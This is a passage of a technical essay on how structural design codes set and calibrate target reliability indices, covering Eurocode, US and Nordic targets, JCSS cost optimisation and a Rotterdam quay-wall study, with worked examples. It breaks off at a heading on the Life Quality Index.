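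Holický and colleagues instead recommend applying the 3.8 target to the whole working life of a CC2 structure, commonly 50 years for buildings and 100 for bridges. An owner who cares about ever losing the structure would have reason to prefer a lifetime target, and de Vries and colleagues accept that a fixed period suits the design of new structures. But under this approach, a temporary building may expose its occupants to a higher yearly risk than a permanent one.

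Choosing a single annual value is harder. For heavy structures, CEN's annual target of 4.7 is stricter than the 50-year target of 3.8, and *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025), which covers a large portfolio of designs, also finds the annual requirement conservative. But the proposed 4.3 could be too low for light roofs under wind or snow. If failures in different years are nearly independent, as in the shared model, an annual β of 4.3 amounts to only 3.3 over 50 years, which is the Eurocode's target for CC1. De Vries and colleagues accept some loss of reliability in "uncommon extreme combinations", and they call their study exploratory. It covers one bridge span and two load ratios, with no wind or snow. Wind and snow are the main loads on many roofs, so a code committee would need to check such cases before adopting 4.3 for buildings.

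## What the target probabilities mean and how they were calibrated

Engineers call the failure probabilities in structural codes notional because they use them to compare designs and set partial factors, not to forecast how many buildings will collapse. A committee that lowers the annual target reliability index from 4.7 to 4.3 allows a calculated failure probability more than six times as high, but it doesn't expect six times as many collapses. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who both worked on the drafting of EN 1990, explain in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that actual failure rates depend mainly on human error. They add that a probability threshold in a code is only a mathematical tool and doesn't make some rate of tragedies acceptable.

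### Why the numbers do not predict collapses

Gross errors are the largest omission. The assumed distributions also matter, as switching the shared model to a Gumbel load showed. Measurements rarely show which distribution is right, because failures depend on extreme loads that few instruments have recorded.

"Failure" in these calculations usually means that one member exceeds a limit state. A steel beam that starts to yield has failed in this sense, although the floor may stay up because neighbouring beams carry some of its load. According to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, the yearly probability that a well-designed frame partly or completely collapses is about a tenth of the probability that a single member fails.

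Design formulas add a further distortion, which Köhler calls hidden safety. Engineers made cautious assumptions about behaviour they poorly understood, and these remain in the formulas. In the data that Köhler and colleagues used for their 810 cases, steel beams are on average 15 per cent stronger in bending than the formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27 per cent stronger. Concrete in compression is 3 per cent weaker. If an engineer using the shared model overlooked a 15 per cent reserve of strength, a design with a calculated β of 4.2 would have an actual β of 4.62 and a seventh of the calculated failure probability.

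An extreme case comes from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, published in 1980 by the National Bureau of Standards, the US federal measurement laboratory. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell calculated a β of 7.4 for a typical brick wall built under inspection. Taken literally, this β means that about one such wall in 15 trillion would fail. Tests had shown that these walls were on average more than five times as strong as the nominal value in the design rules. For the same wall built without inspection, β was 4.7.

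### A calculated rate and an observed one

Observed failure rates for buildings are hard to find. Calgaro and Gulvanessian instead give a British death rate from a 1999 article by Stuart Reid, of about 0.14 people per million killed by structural failure each year. They don't say which years the figure covers. In a country of 56 million, roughly Britain's population in the 1970s, that rate would mean about eight deaths a year.

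A death rate has to be converted before it can be compared with a target. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, writes the connection as

Pd = Pf × P(d|f),

where Pd is a person's yearly risk of death, Pf is the yearly failure probability, and P(d|f) is the chance that the person dies if the structure fails. He warns that P(d|f) is difficult to assess. If it is 1 in 10, the British figure implies a yearly failure probability of 1.4 in a million, which happens to equal the Eurocode's one-year equivalent for CC2. If it is 1 in 100, the implied probability is ten times higher.

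So the observed and calculated figures could agree, but this would prove little because the observed deaths include those caused by gross errors, which the target leaves out. The target also applies to a single structural member, while the deaths result from failures of whole buildings or large parts of them. *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008) attributes structural failures mainly to natural disasters, human errors or a combination of the two. If errors cause most of the deaths, sound designs must fail less often than the British figure suggests.

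The National Academies report that classical reliability analysis gives annual failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million for buildings, bridges, dams and similar structures. They acknowledge that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept.

### Calibration step by step

Since collapse statistics can't supply a target, committees have mostly taken one from existing designs. The shared model can show how this works.

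Suppose an old code requires p = 3 for every structure. The committee picks three typical designs that differ only in how much the load varies, with coefficients of variation of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. It calculates β for each and gets 4.47, 3.43 and 2.81. It adopts the average, 3.57, as its target.

It then needs a rule that brings all three designs closer to 3.57. It decides to require an average strength of c times the characteristic load, which makes the rule stricter for more variable loads. The committee chooses the c that minimises

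Σ (βᵢ − 3.57)²,

where the sum covers the three designs. The answer is 1.74.

| Load's coefficient of variation | p, old code | β, old code | Characteristic load | p, new code | β, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.00 | 4.47 | 1.47 | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 1.75 | 3.05 | 3.48 |
| 0.40 | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.05 | 3.57 | 3.23 |

The average β hardly changes, but the difference in β between the safest and least safe designs shrinks from 1.65 to 0.60. The design with the steadiest load now needs 14 per cent less strength, and the one with the most variable load needs 19 per cent more.

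A real calibration adjusts several partial factors, covers many more designs, and gives common designs more weight. Köhler and colleagues tried this on the new Eurocode. They allowed each type of variable load its own factor, instead of the code's single value of 1.5. The best fit was 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed loads, while the factor on permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They describe the results as preliminary.

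Engineers have calibrated codes this way since the 1970s. But Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, reports that the Eurocode committees for individual materials still don't generally use the method, probably because they find it too complex.

### The American targets of 1980

The National Bureau of Standards study followed the same steps on a national scale. American engineers used separate standards for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and its four authors wanted one set of load factors for all of them. They calculated β for members designed under the rules of 1979, with loads covering a 50-year period:

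| Loads | β of typical existing members | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent and live (occupancy) | 2.5 for steel beams, 2.8 for concrete beams | 3.0 |
| Permanent and snow | 2.9 for steel beams, 3.1 for concrete beams | 3.0 |
| With wind | About 2 where wind dominates, higher elsewhere | 2.5 |
| With earthquake | 1.5 to 1.6 in Los Angeles, 2.0 to 2.1 in Boston | 1.75 |

Across all members, β ranged from 1.5 for some metal tension members to more than 7 for some masonry walls. The targets are therefore rounded judgements about the typical β of common designs.

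The earthquake target is a notional value and may reveal little about real buildings. Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means a 4 per cent chance of failure in 50 years. Ellingwood and his co-authors suspected that buildings resist wind and earthquakes better than the calculation suggests, partly because cladding and neighbouring members share the load. The old codes also allowed higher stresses under wind or earthquake loads, and structures designed that way didn't seem to have problems. Ellingwood's team kept the lower values and left it to the profession to justify or raise them.

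To choose the load factors, they minimised squared differences in required strength, weighted by how common each design situation was:

Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ,target − Rᵢ,code)².

Here Rᵢ,target is the nominal strength a member needs to meet the target exactly, and Rᵢ,code is the strength the proposed factors require. Excess strength counts as much as an equal shortfall, even though a shortfall is more dangerous. The weights were the authors' best estimates and were not based on extensive data.

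The best factor on permanent loads was about 1.10 by calculation, but they set it at 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept such a low value. With the factor fixed at 1.2, both 1.6 and 1.7 worked for live and snow loads, and they chose 1.6.

The American loading standard adopted the new factors in 1982 and became ASCE 7 three years later. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood's retrospective for NIST, notes that the load criteria had remained essentially unchanged up to the 1998 edition. The current ASCE 7 has a fuller set of targets, which vary with the building's use and the type of failure.

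### The Nordic table of 1978

The Nordic Committee on Building Regulations (NKB) had already published a table of one-year targets, which Vrouwenvelder reproduces. The targets vary with the type of failure as well as its consequences. A ductile member bends or stretches visibly before it breaks, so people may have time to leave, while a brittle one breaks suddenly.

| Consequences | Ductile | Ductile, no extra capacity | Brittle |
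|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

EN 1990's classes don't distinguish between types of failure, but its one-year β targets of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 match the Nordic values for brittle failure, which may be a coincidence. Vrouwenvelder also lists 1981 German work by König and Hosser with a β of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, the same pair that EN 1990 later used for CC2.

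According to Vrouwenvelder, the central value comes from calibration to earlier codes, and the differences between classes come from economic losses, human safety and environmental damage. The Nordic figures fit this, since they rise in nearly equal steps around 4.2.

In 1978 the Euro-International Concrete Committee (CEB) proposed a table of 50-year failure probabilities, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, according to the number of people in danger and the economic losses. Calgaro and Gulvanessian report that the committee considered the table too sensitive and left it out of its 1990 model code.

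### Three readings of a target

Köhler distinguishes three things that a committee may mean by a target, and objects to all of them.

Köhler treats β as a property of the engineer's analysis rather than of the structure itself, so its value changes with the engineer's assumptions. Two competent engineers could calculate 3.4 and 4.1 for the same beam, and no measurement of the beam alone would show which was right. Köhler therefore considers it a misconception to read a target β as an absolute requirement that an authority sets and every structure must have, although this is the most common reading.

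A target can also come from optimisation, which balances the cost of extra strength against the expected cost of failure. For ordinary structures, this leads to the JCSS target reliability index of 4.2 for a one-year reference period. Köhler objects that some design formulas are much more cautious than others, often to an unknown extent, so partial factors tuned to a calculated 4.2 may produce quite different levels of safety in a steel beam and a masonry wall. Committees also tend to assume that every design in a calibration has moderate failure consequences and a medium cost of safety.

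The remaining option is to use the average β of designs made under an accepted code, as the American study did. Köhler likes the robustness of this approach, but points out that it can't show whether the accepted code was safe enough. He would prefer to choose partial factors by minimising expected costs, without any target β.

### "Minimum" and "target" in EN 1990

EN 1990:2002 uses the same β values in two annexes with different meanings. Annex B, on consequence classes, calls them minimum values, while Annex C, on calibration, calls them target values, which Köhler takes to mean values that designs should reach on average. The JCSS defines target reliability as the required minimum, which blurs the distinction further.

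Whether 3.8 is an average or a minimum makes a large difference when β varies as much as it does under the Eurocodes. Köhler and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.46 with formula 8.12. Assuming a normal distribution with that standard deviation, half of all designs fall below 3.8 if it is the average. If 3.8 is a minimum that only 5 per cent of designs may miss, the average has to be about 4.56, which would take about 28 per cent more strength by the shared model.

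Calgaro and Gulvanessian discuss a compromise in which the code narrows the spread of the reliability index and lowers its average, so that the same 5 per cent of structures falls below 3.8. With the recalibrated spread of 0.24, an average of 4.19 would be enough.

Narrowing the spread of β also prevents failures, even if the average β stays the same. Failure probability rises so steeply as β falls that the weakest designs account for most of the expected failures. With an average β of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.46, the average 50-year failure probability is 3.4 in 10,000, nearly four times the probability for a design with a β of exactly 3.74. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.24 lowers the average failure probability to 1.4 in 10,000, an improvement that a committee would miss if it looked only at the average β.

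### The dispute over 4.7

Köhler has four complaints about the Eurocode's one-year target of 4.7 for CC2. It is higher than the reliability he calculates for designs made with the Eurocode's own partial factors. Attempts to derive a target from optimisation or life safety don't support it. It is high compared with most earlier codes. He could also find no document explaining how it was derived. In the shared model, a β of 4.7 requires 18 per cent more strength than the 4.2 that optimisation suggests, so the difference would matter if designers had to meet the target in practice.

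The German work of 1981 partly addresses the complaint about documentation because it shows that the figure has a history, but the figure's earlier appearance doesn't justify it.

CEN's description of 4.7 as a theoretical upper bound is a better defence, because it leaves 3.8 over 50 years as the real requirement. Existing designs come much closer to 3.8. Köhler and colleagues calculated averages for the three load formulas that are 0.06 to 0.32 below it, while *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target, with a non-negligible share of designs below it. The two studies use different probabilistic models, which may explain the disagreement. Neither gives much support for using 4.7 as a yearly requirement for all structures, and Köhler's complaint is justified wherever an engineer uses it that way.

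*The target reliability of the eurocodes* argues that the Eurocodes are not cautious enough because their partial factors on variable loads are too low. It attributes this to calculations that combine one-year loads with a target meant for the whole service life. It recommends using service-life loads with 3.8 as the reference, which would also remove the need for a separate one-year value but make many structures more expensive.

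*A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion about target reliability in the second-generation Eurocodes as ongoing.

### Is accepted practice safe enough?

Calibrating to past practice assumes that past practice was good enough. Calgaro and Gulvanessian defend this assumption by comparing risks of death. The British risk from structural failure, 0.14 per million a year, is far below the 4 per million they list for building fires in Australia or the 300 per million for American road accidents in 1969. This is good evidence that buildings, together with the checking and inspection behind them, are safe compared with other everyday risks. It is much weaker evidence that the partial factors are adequate, because human error causes so many of the failures.

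For the same reason, a moderate change in the factors would hardly show up in failure records, so the lack of additional reported failures in countries with the less demanding load formulas proves little. With the averages and spreads that Köhler and colleagues calculated, formula 8.12 implies about 7 failures per million members a year and formula 8.14 about 11. Differences in workmanship, weather and reporting could easily hide four extra failures per million.

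A low death toll also can't show whether buildings are safer than they need to be. Calgaro and Gulvanessian mention that France valued a life at €0.6 million, and that by this measure the reliability levels in codes are very high. They consider the sum too low and believe the public would never accept the extra collapses that weaker buildings would bring. They may be right, but this is a claim about public opinion, which the failure record doesn't measure.

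The charge of circularity applies most clearly when a committee combines past practice with optimisation. The cost of failure is hard to estimate, so Köhler describes a way to infer it from existing codes by assuming they are optimal on average. He calls the assumption strong but reasonable, because current codes don't prevent society from building what it needs and people seem to accept the risk. But a committee that infers the cost of failure from a code and then uses that cost to optimise the same code will get the old reliability back. If the old code was too cautious, the inferred cost will be too high, and the new code will be too cautious as well.

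Defenders of calibration can reply that a relative comparison works without knowing the true level of safety. In the three-design example, suppose all the structures are 15 per cent stronger than the committee thinks. The average β under the old code is then 4.01 instead of 3.57. If the committee discovers this and repeats the calibration with 4.01 as its target, c changes only from 1.74 to 1.73. The bias nearly cancels out because it raises β under both codes. With a fixed target of 3.57, the same discovery would lower c to 1.52, and the new structures would be 13 per cent weaker.

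This reply works for a committee that wants to even out reliability without changing its general level. It doesn't remove the circularity, since the calibration gives nearly the same c whether the true average is 3.57 or 4.01. The reply also requires the bias to affect all designs similarly. If one formula has a hidden reserve of 15 per cent and another has none, designs with the same calculated reliability are not equally safe.

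Past practice is also a weaker guide when construction changes quickly. According to NIST's retrospective, judgement and experience work well while a technology is stable or evolves slowly, because engineers have time to learn from failures. The second-generation Eurocodes cover structural glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membrane structures, which have a much shorter record than steel or concrete. A committee writing rules for load-bearing glass has few old designs to average, so it has to borrow a target from other materials or work out what extra safety is worth.

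## Choosing a target by minimising expected cost

A committee can value extra safety by comparing its price with the losses it prevents. The owner pays for stronger beams once, and they slightly reduce the chance of collapse in every later year. In the design with the lowest total expected cost, one more dollar spent on strength would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. That design's failure probability can then serve as the target for similar structures. Rackwitz put this comparison into a formula, and Holický and colleagues trace the JCSS targets to one of his studies.

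### Rackwitz's optimisation

The designer again controls only p, which scales the average strength. In today's money, the total expected cost in Köhler's version is

C(p) = (C0 + CI·p) + (C0 + CI·p + H) · Pf(p)/γ + (C0 + CI·p + D) · ω/γ.

The three terms cover construction, failures, and the replacement of structures that have become obsolete.

- C0 is the part of the construction cost that doesn't depend on p, such as design work and installations.
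- CI is the cost of one more unit of p. If several changes to the design would add strength, CI is the price of the cheapest.
- H is the cost of a failure beyond rebuilding, including damaged property, interrupted business, and compensation for injuries, deaths and environmental damage.
- Pf(p) is the yearly failure probability.
- γ is the yearly interest rate after inflation.
- ω is the obsolescence rate, the yearly chance that the structure stops being useful. An expected life of 50 years gives 2 per cent.
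- D is the cost of demolition.

The formula assumes renewal, meaning that whenever a structure fails or becomes obsolete, somebody builds another by the same rule, indefinitely. Köhler stresses that it is the decision that recurs, so the replacement need not be a copy of the old building. A hotel may replace an office block, but the same code still governs its strength. Because each failure leads to rebuilding, the construction cost appears again in the failure term. The division by γ also follows from renewal, because a cost of $1 every year forever is worth $1/γ today, or about $33 when γ is 3 per cent.

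Setting the derivative of C(p) to zero and multiplying by γ gives

−dPf/dp = CI(γ + ω + Pf) / (C0 + CI·p + H).

Pf is tiny compared with γ + ω, and CI·p is usually small compared with C0, so

−dPf/dp ≈ CI(γ + ω) / (C0 + H).

D drops out because demolition costs the same whatever p is. Multiplying both sides by C0 + H shows that, at the best p, the yearly loss prevented by one more unit of p (the left side) equals the yearly cost of that unit (the right side), which is made up of interest and a contribution to its eventual replacement.

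### An office building

An office building might have C0 = $10 million, CI = $0.3 million and H = $30 million, with an interest rate of 3 per cent and an obsolescence rate of 2 per cent. One more unit of p then costs (0.03 + 0.02) × $0.3 million, or $15,000 a year.

In the shared model, the left side of the condition is

−dPf/dp = φ(β) / (0.329p),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At p = 3, extra strength prevents losses at a rate of about $44,500 a year per unit, so it is well worth its price. At p = 4 the rate is only about $1,100. It equals $15,000 at p = 3.29, where β is 3.71 and the failure probability is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

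The next table shows the costs that depend on p, in millions of today's dollars. The cost of strength includes its share of future replacements. For simplicity, each failure costs a fixed $40 million, which leaves out the small term CI·p.

| p | Yearly β | Yearly Pf | Cost of strength | Expected cost of failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.88 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 | 2.65 | 3.90 |
| 3.00 | 3.43 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
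| 3.29 | 3.71 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.64 | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| 3.92 | 4.25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.96 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| 4.55 | 4.70 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.28 | less than 0.01 | 2.28 |

The sum rises much faster below the optimum than above it. Setting β 0.5 too low costs about $490,000, compared with about $170,000 for setting it 0.5 too high. A committee that is unsure of its figures therefore has an economic reason to round the target up.

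Only the average values of the costs matter, because the total cost rises in proportion to each of them. An engineer who thinks a collapse is equally likely to cost $10 million or $50 million can use the average of $30 million. Köhler notes an exception for structures whose occupants help to cause the failure. A grandstand is most likely to collapse when it is full, so using its average occupancy over the year would understate the expected deaths.

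### A tenfold loss for 19 per cent more strength

Now suppose that a collapse would cost ten times as much, or 100 times, while the price of strength stays the same:

| C0 + H | Optimal p | Yearly β | Yearly Pf | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 3.29 | 3.71 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | $4,100 |
| $400 million | 3.92 | 4.25 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ | $4,300 |
| $4 billion | 4.59 | 4.72 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | $4,600 |

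The tenfold loss justifies about 19 per cent more strength, which adds about $190,000 to the construction cost. The optimal failure probability falls by a factor of 9.5, so the expected loss per year hardly changes.

The near-inverse relationship comes from the shape of the normal distribution far from its centre, where φ(β) is roughly β times Pf. Substituting this into the condition for the optimum gives

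Pf ≈ [CI(γ + ω) / (C0 + H)] × (0.329p / β).

As the loss grows, p and β rise together, so the last factor barely changes, going from 0.292 to 0.304 when the loss increases tenfold. Pf is therefore almost inversely proportional to C0 + H.

The extra safety costs little because failure in this model requires an unusually heavy load, an unusually weak structure or both, and such combinations soon become rare as the margin widens. Near the office's optimum, 1 per cent more strength reduces the failure probability by about 11 per cent. The result doesn't depend on the load being lognormal. With a Gumbel load, the extra strength justified by a loss ten times as large rises only to about 20 per cent. However, the result assumes that strength can prevent the failure.

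### Gross errors and the optimum

Some failures would happen at any reasonable p. Suppose that serious mistakes, such as a missing connection, bring down 2 office buildings in 10,000 every year however strong their beams are. The actual failure probability is then about 3 in 10,000, three times the calculated one. The mistakes add about $270,000 to the expected cost of failure in every row of the office table, so the lowest sum is still at p = 3.29. Köhler draws the same conclusion from the formula, which depends on how fast Pf changes with p and hardly at all on the absolute value of Pf.

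This result lets a committee derive a target without knowing how often builders make mistakes. It assumes that p has little or no effect on the failures those mistakes cause, which isn't true of all mistakes. If 1 building in 100 has only two-thirds of its intended strength, a larger p prevents some of the defective buildings from failing, and the optimal p in the office example rises from 3.29 to 3.40. That is a change of only about 3 per cent for a severe and fairly common mistake, so the result is still a reasonable approximation.

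### The JCSS table

The JCSS used cost-benefit analysis of simple, representative structures to set nine one-year reliability targets, which it calls tentative. ISO 2394 (ISO, 2015) lists the same targets but puts the optimisation in an informative annex.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences, ρ below about 2 | Moderate consequences, ρ from 2 to 5 | Large consequences, ρ from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
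| Large | 3.1 (10⁻³) | 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
| Normal | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Small | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

The consequence ratio ρ is construction cost plus direct failure cost, divided by construction cost. Köhler writes it as

ρ = 1 + H/C0.

The office building has a ρ of 4, which puts it in the middle column. JCSS regards the central value, 4.2, as the target for the most common design situation.

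Because ρ is a ratio, a smaller loss can lead to a higher class. A $2 million shed whose collapse would do $10 million of further damage has a ρ of 6, while a $100 million hall with $80 million of further damage has a ρ of 1.8. This can make economic sense, because strengthening the hall probably costs far more. But the JCSS also describes each class by the risk to life and gives examples, with theatres in the highest class. If the hall is a theatre, its ratio puts it in a lower class than the JCSS example does.

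The target β varies more with the cost of safety than with the consequences of failure. It falls by 1.0 or 1.1 from the bottom row to the top, and rises by 0.5 to 0.7 from the left column to the right.

### Adjustments for particular structures

When safety costs more, the target reliability is lower because the same money prevents fewer failures. In the approximate formula, the optimal failure probability, Pf, is nearly proportional to the cost of safety, CI, so quadrupling CI nearly quadruples the optimal Pf.

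Large uncertainty also lowers the optimal reliability. The JCSS recommends a lower reliability class when the load or the strength has a coefficient of variation above 40 per cent, as is common for earthquakes and accidental loads. If the yearly load on the office building had a coefficient of variation of 50 per cent, the optimal β would fall to 3.48 even though p would rise to 5.07. The owner would pay for over 50 per cent more strength and still accept two and a half times the failure probability, because each unit of strength would add less reliability. The JCSS recommends a higher class when both coefficients of variation are below 10 per cent, because reaching it then takes little effort.

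Brittle failure raises the target because it comes without warning. Köhler accounts for this with a higher H. The JCSS distinguishes the same three types of failure as the Nordic table of 1978 but gives no separate β values for them. In *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, Vrouwenvelder finds that the degree of warning plays an unclear role in codes generally. In the office example, the Nordic step of about 0.5 in β would be optimal only if a sudden collapse cost eight or nine times as much as a gradual one, which is plausible for a crowded hall but probably not for a warehouse.

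Existing structures get lower targets because strengthening them is expensive. A designer can strengthen a planned building by specifying a thicker beam, but strengthening a finished one may mean opening ceilings and moving tenants out. Holický and colleagues suggest that an existing structure might move from the normal-cost row to the large-cost row, which lowers the target for an office building from 4.2 to 3.3. The lower target allows about 36 times the failure probability, which the shared model would justify only if strengthening cost nearly 40 times as much. They also distinguish the level below which an owner has to act from the level to aim for once work begins, which is close to the target for new structures.

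The JCSS allows a reduction of half a class or a full class for structures designed to last less than about 10 years. It asks for higher reliability when a structure has several equally important ways to fail, because the table applies to the whole structure or its dominant failure mode. It gives no general rule for quality assurance, which adds cost and so favours a lower class, but also reduces uncertainty and so favours a higher one.

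### When ρ exceeds 10

The table stops at a ρ of 10. If ρ is higher and H is also large in absolute terms, the JCSS regards the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built at all. The condition on H excludes cheap objects that do modest damage, such as a $20,000 sign that could wreck a $300,000 shopfront, even though its ρ is 16.

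The office building with a $400 million loss has a ρ of 40, so the JCSS wouldn't let its designer simply adopt the optimal β of 4.25. Rackwitz's formula finds the p with the lowest expected cost for a structure that somebody has already decided to build. It leaves out the structure's benefits, so it can't show when even the best design is a bad investment.

In the shared model, even an extreme loss is rarely a reason not to build, because a little more strength keeps the expected yearly loss near $4,000. But if gross errors add a 2 in 10,000 chance of failure each year, whatever the value of p, their expected cost is $8,000 a year when a collapse costs $40 million and $80,000 a year when it costs $400 million. Over all future years, the $80,000 a year is worth about $2.7 million today, more than a quarter of the building's construction cost. Gross errors don't change the optimal p for either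 loss, but they are a much stronger reason not to build when a collapse costs $400 million. A full analysis therefore has to estimate the failures they cause, even though the choice of p doesn't depend on them.

### Quay walls in Rotterdam

The method has been most useful where ordinary building targets fit poorly. *Risk-based target reliability indices for quay walls* (Roubos, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2018) applied it to walls that hold back 20 metres of soil and water in a commercial port. The paper divided the walls into 40-metre sections costing about €1 million each and treated failures in different sections as independent.

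They examined two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, the steel retaining wall yields. In a geotechnical failure, the soil gives way. For each kind they ran a detailed computer model of soil and wall with two sets of dimensions, to see how much reliability the larger dimensions added. Cost experts at the port priced the difference. The base calculation used a 3 per cent discount rate and a 50-year life:

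| Type of failure | Cost of one more unit of β | Cost of failure | Optimal yearly β | Optimal 50-year β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | €60,000 | €5 million | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Geotechnical | €20,000 | €15 million | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A geotechnical failure costs three times as much and a third as much to prevent, so the ratio of failure cost to prevention cost is nine times higher. This makes the optimal yearly failure probability 11 times lower, which is close to the inverse proportion in the office example.

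Both optima are below the 50-year β of 3.8 that the Dutch quay-wall handbook gives for conventional walls retaining more than 5 metres. Few people work near a quay wall, and a large port can usually move ships to another berth. However, the optimum for structural failure is sensitive to the cost of failure. Roubos and colleagues found that it drops steeply when failure costs less than about €10 million, and they used a figure of €5 million. The failure costs came partly from a questionnaire, and many experts found them hard to estimate. Because extra safety is cheap compared with the whole wall, they strongly recommend also counting damage to the port's reputation, which would raise the optimum.

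For walls where soil strength is a major uncertainty, Roubos and colleagues propose yearly reliability targets of 2.8, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.2 for four consequence classes. A berth in a port with spare capacity belongs in the lowest class, and a wall used by cruise ships in the highest of the four. A fifth class, for major dams and primary flood defences, has no general target and requires a project-specific study. The criteria for this class include a ρ above 10. Roubos and colleagues calculate ρ by dividing only the direct failure cost by the construction cost, so their value is 1 lower than the JCSS ratio for the same wall.

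### Which row, and which costs?

The JCSS gives numerical limits for its columns but not for its rows. Its description of the normal row includes the phrase "relative cost of safety measure" without a figure. Köhler argues that this makes any choice of target ambiguous, which fits badly with the rigour of the reliability analysis that follows. In his teaching slides, *Target Reliability II*, he accepts the coarse classes as consistent with the available information but admits that assigning structures to them is difficult.

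The shared model gives an idea of what the rows might mean. With ρ at 4 and rates adding up to 5 per cent, the three targets in the middle column are optimal when CI is about 15, 0.4 and 0.15 per cent of C0. The office building's CI is 3 per cent of C0, which falls between the values for the large and normal rows, and its optimal β of 3.71 lies between their targets of 3.3 and 4.2. A designer choosing a row could justify either, although the calculated failure probabilities for the two targets differ by a factor of 36.

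Köhler would replace the nine cells with a curve. The designer calculates

(C0 + H) / [CI(γ + ω)],

which is about 2,700 for the office building, and reads off the optimal β. This avoids the jumps between classes, but the designer has to know CI. *Effect of decision parameter efficiency on target reliability*, by Way, de Koker and Viljoen (2022), points to a further difficulty. Optimising a generic model and optimising a specific design can give different targets, because the chosen design change may become more or less effective as reliability rises. A thicker concrete slab, for example, is stronger but also heavier, so part of the added strength goes into carrying the added weight.

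The columns are also ambiguous. Holický and colleagues find it unclear what the JCSS means by "direct" failure costs, and they choose to include indirect ones. If the office building's direct losses were $8 million and the other $22 million came from interrupted business, counting only the direct losses would lower ρ from 4 to 1.8 and the target in the normal row from 4.2 to 3.7.

### The discount rate

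A higher interest rate lowers the target because it shrinks the present value of future losses. Köhler puts the rate for public decisions at roughly 2 to 5 per cent, chosen with future generations in mind, and notes that private investors typically use a higher one. In the office example, the optimal β is 3.77 at 2 per cent and 3.63 at 5 per cent. For an investor who requires 10 per cent, it is 3.49, which gives more than twice the failure probability of the 3 per cent design.

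Even a rate close to zero would raise β only to about 3.93, because the owner still expects to replace the building, including its extra strength, after 50 years on average. Holický (2017), in *Reliability required for heritage structures*, likewise concludes that the discount rate matters less than the costs of construction, failure and safety. His plots of the optimum don't test this directly, since they keep the discount rate at 3 per cent and vary the cost ratios by factors of up to 1,000. But the shared model supports his conclusion for rates within the public range. A tenfold error in H, which is easy to make for a historic building whose artistic value has no market price, would matter much more than a choice between 2 and 5 per cent.

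### The missing column in the Eurocode

EN 1990 grades reliability by consequences alone, even though the cost of safety affects the target more than consequences do in the JCSS table. Vrouwenvelder observes that most national and regional codes likewise leave this cost out. Codes may account for it indirectly by treating accidental loads or existing structures differently.

The omission makes some structures more expensive than the optimisation would justify. In the office example, raising the yearly β from its optimum to 4.2 requires 17 per cent more strength when the load's coefficient of variation is 30 per cent, and 43 per cent more when it is 50 per cent. The Eurocode's one-year target of 4.7 for ordinary buildings would require even more strength.

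The Eurocode's approach has the advantage of simplicity. A designer can judge whether a collapse would kill many people more easily than what one more unit of p would cost. Setting targets by cost as well would also give developers a reason to claim that safety is expensive in their case, and the authorities would have to check those claims. One target per consequence class may be good enough for ordinary beams and columns, where the price of extra strength probably varies less than the JCSS rows allow for. The argument is weaker for existing buildings, where that price varies widely.

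A cost column may also be unfair, because it allows a higher risk in buildings that are expensive to strengthen, even though a collapse there is just as dangerous for the people inside. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, point out that the JCSS targets don't guarantee an acceptable level of life safety, because they come from monetary optimisation. ISO 2394 therefore combines them with separate minimum reliabilities.

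## Life safety limits and the Life Quality Index

The cheapest design can still be too dangerous for the people inside. Rackwitz's formula counts a death only through the compensation included in H. The optimal reliability is therefore lower for an owner who expects to pay little for each death, although a collapse would be just as deadly. JCSS concedes that optimisation works mainly where economic losses dominate, and that the best reliability level is more controversial where people could die. Köhler adds that a society's preferences about safety of life can't depend on how profitable a project is.

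Someone other than the owner therefore has to set a limit. In *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design*, Sykora, Holicky and colleagues leave private costs and benefits to optimisation but want society to set the limits for human safety, so that risks are uniform across industries and everyday activities.

ISO 2394 sets its life safety limit by the marginal life-saving cost principle. The designer must keep adding strength as long as saving one more life this way costs no more than a fixed sum, the societal willingness to pay (SWTP). Pandey and Nathwani (2004) describe the SWTP as an acceptable level of public spending in exchange for a lower risk of death. ISO recommends using the Life Quality Index (LQI) of Nathwani, Lind and Pandey to set it.

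### Deriving the index

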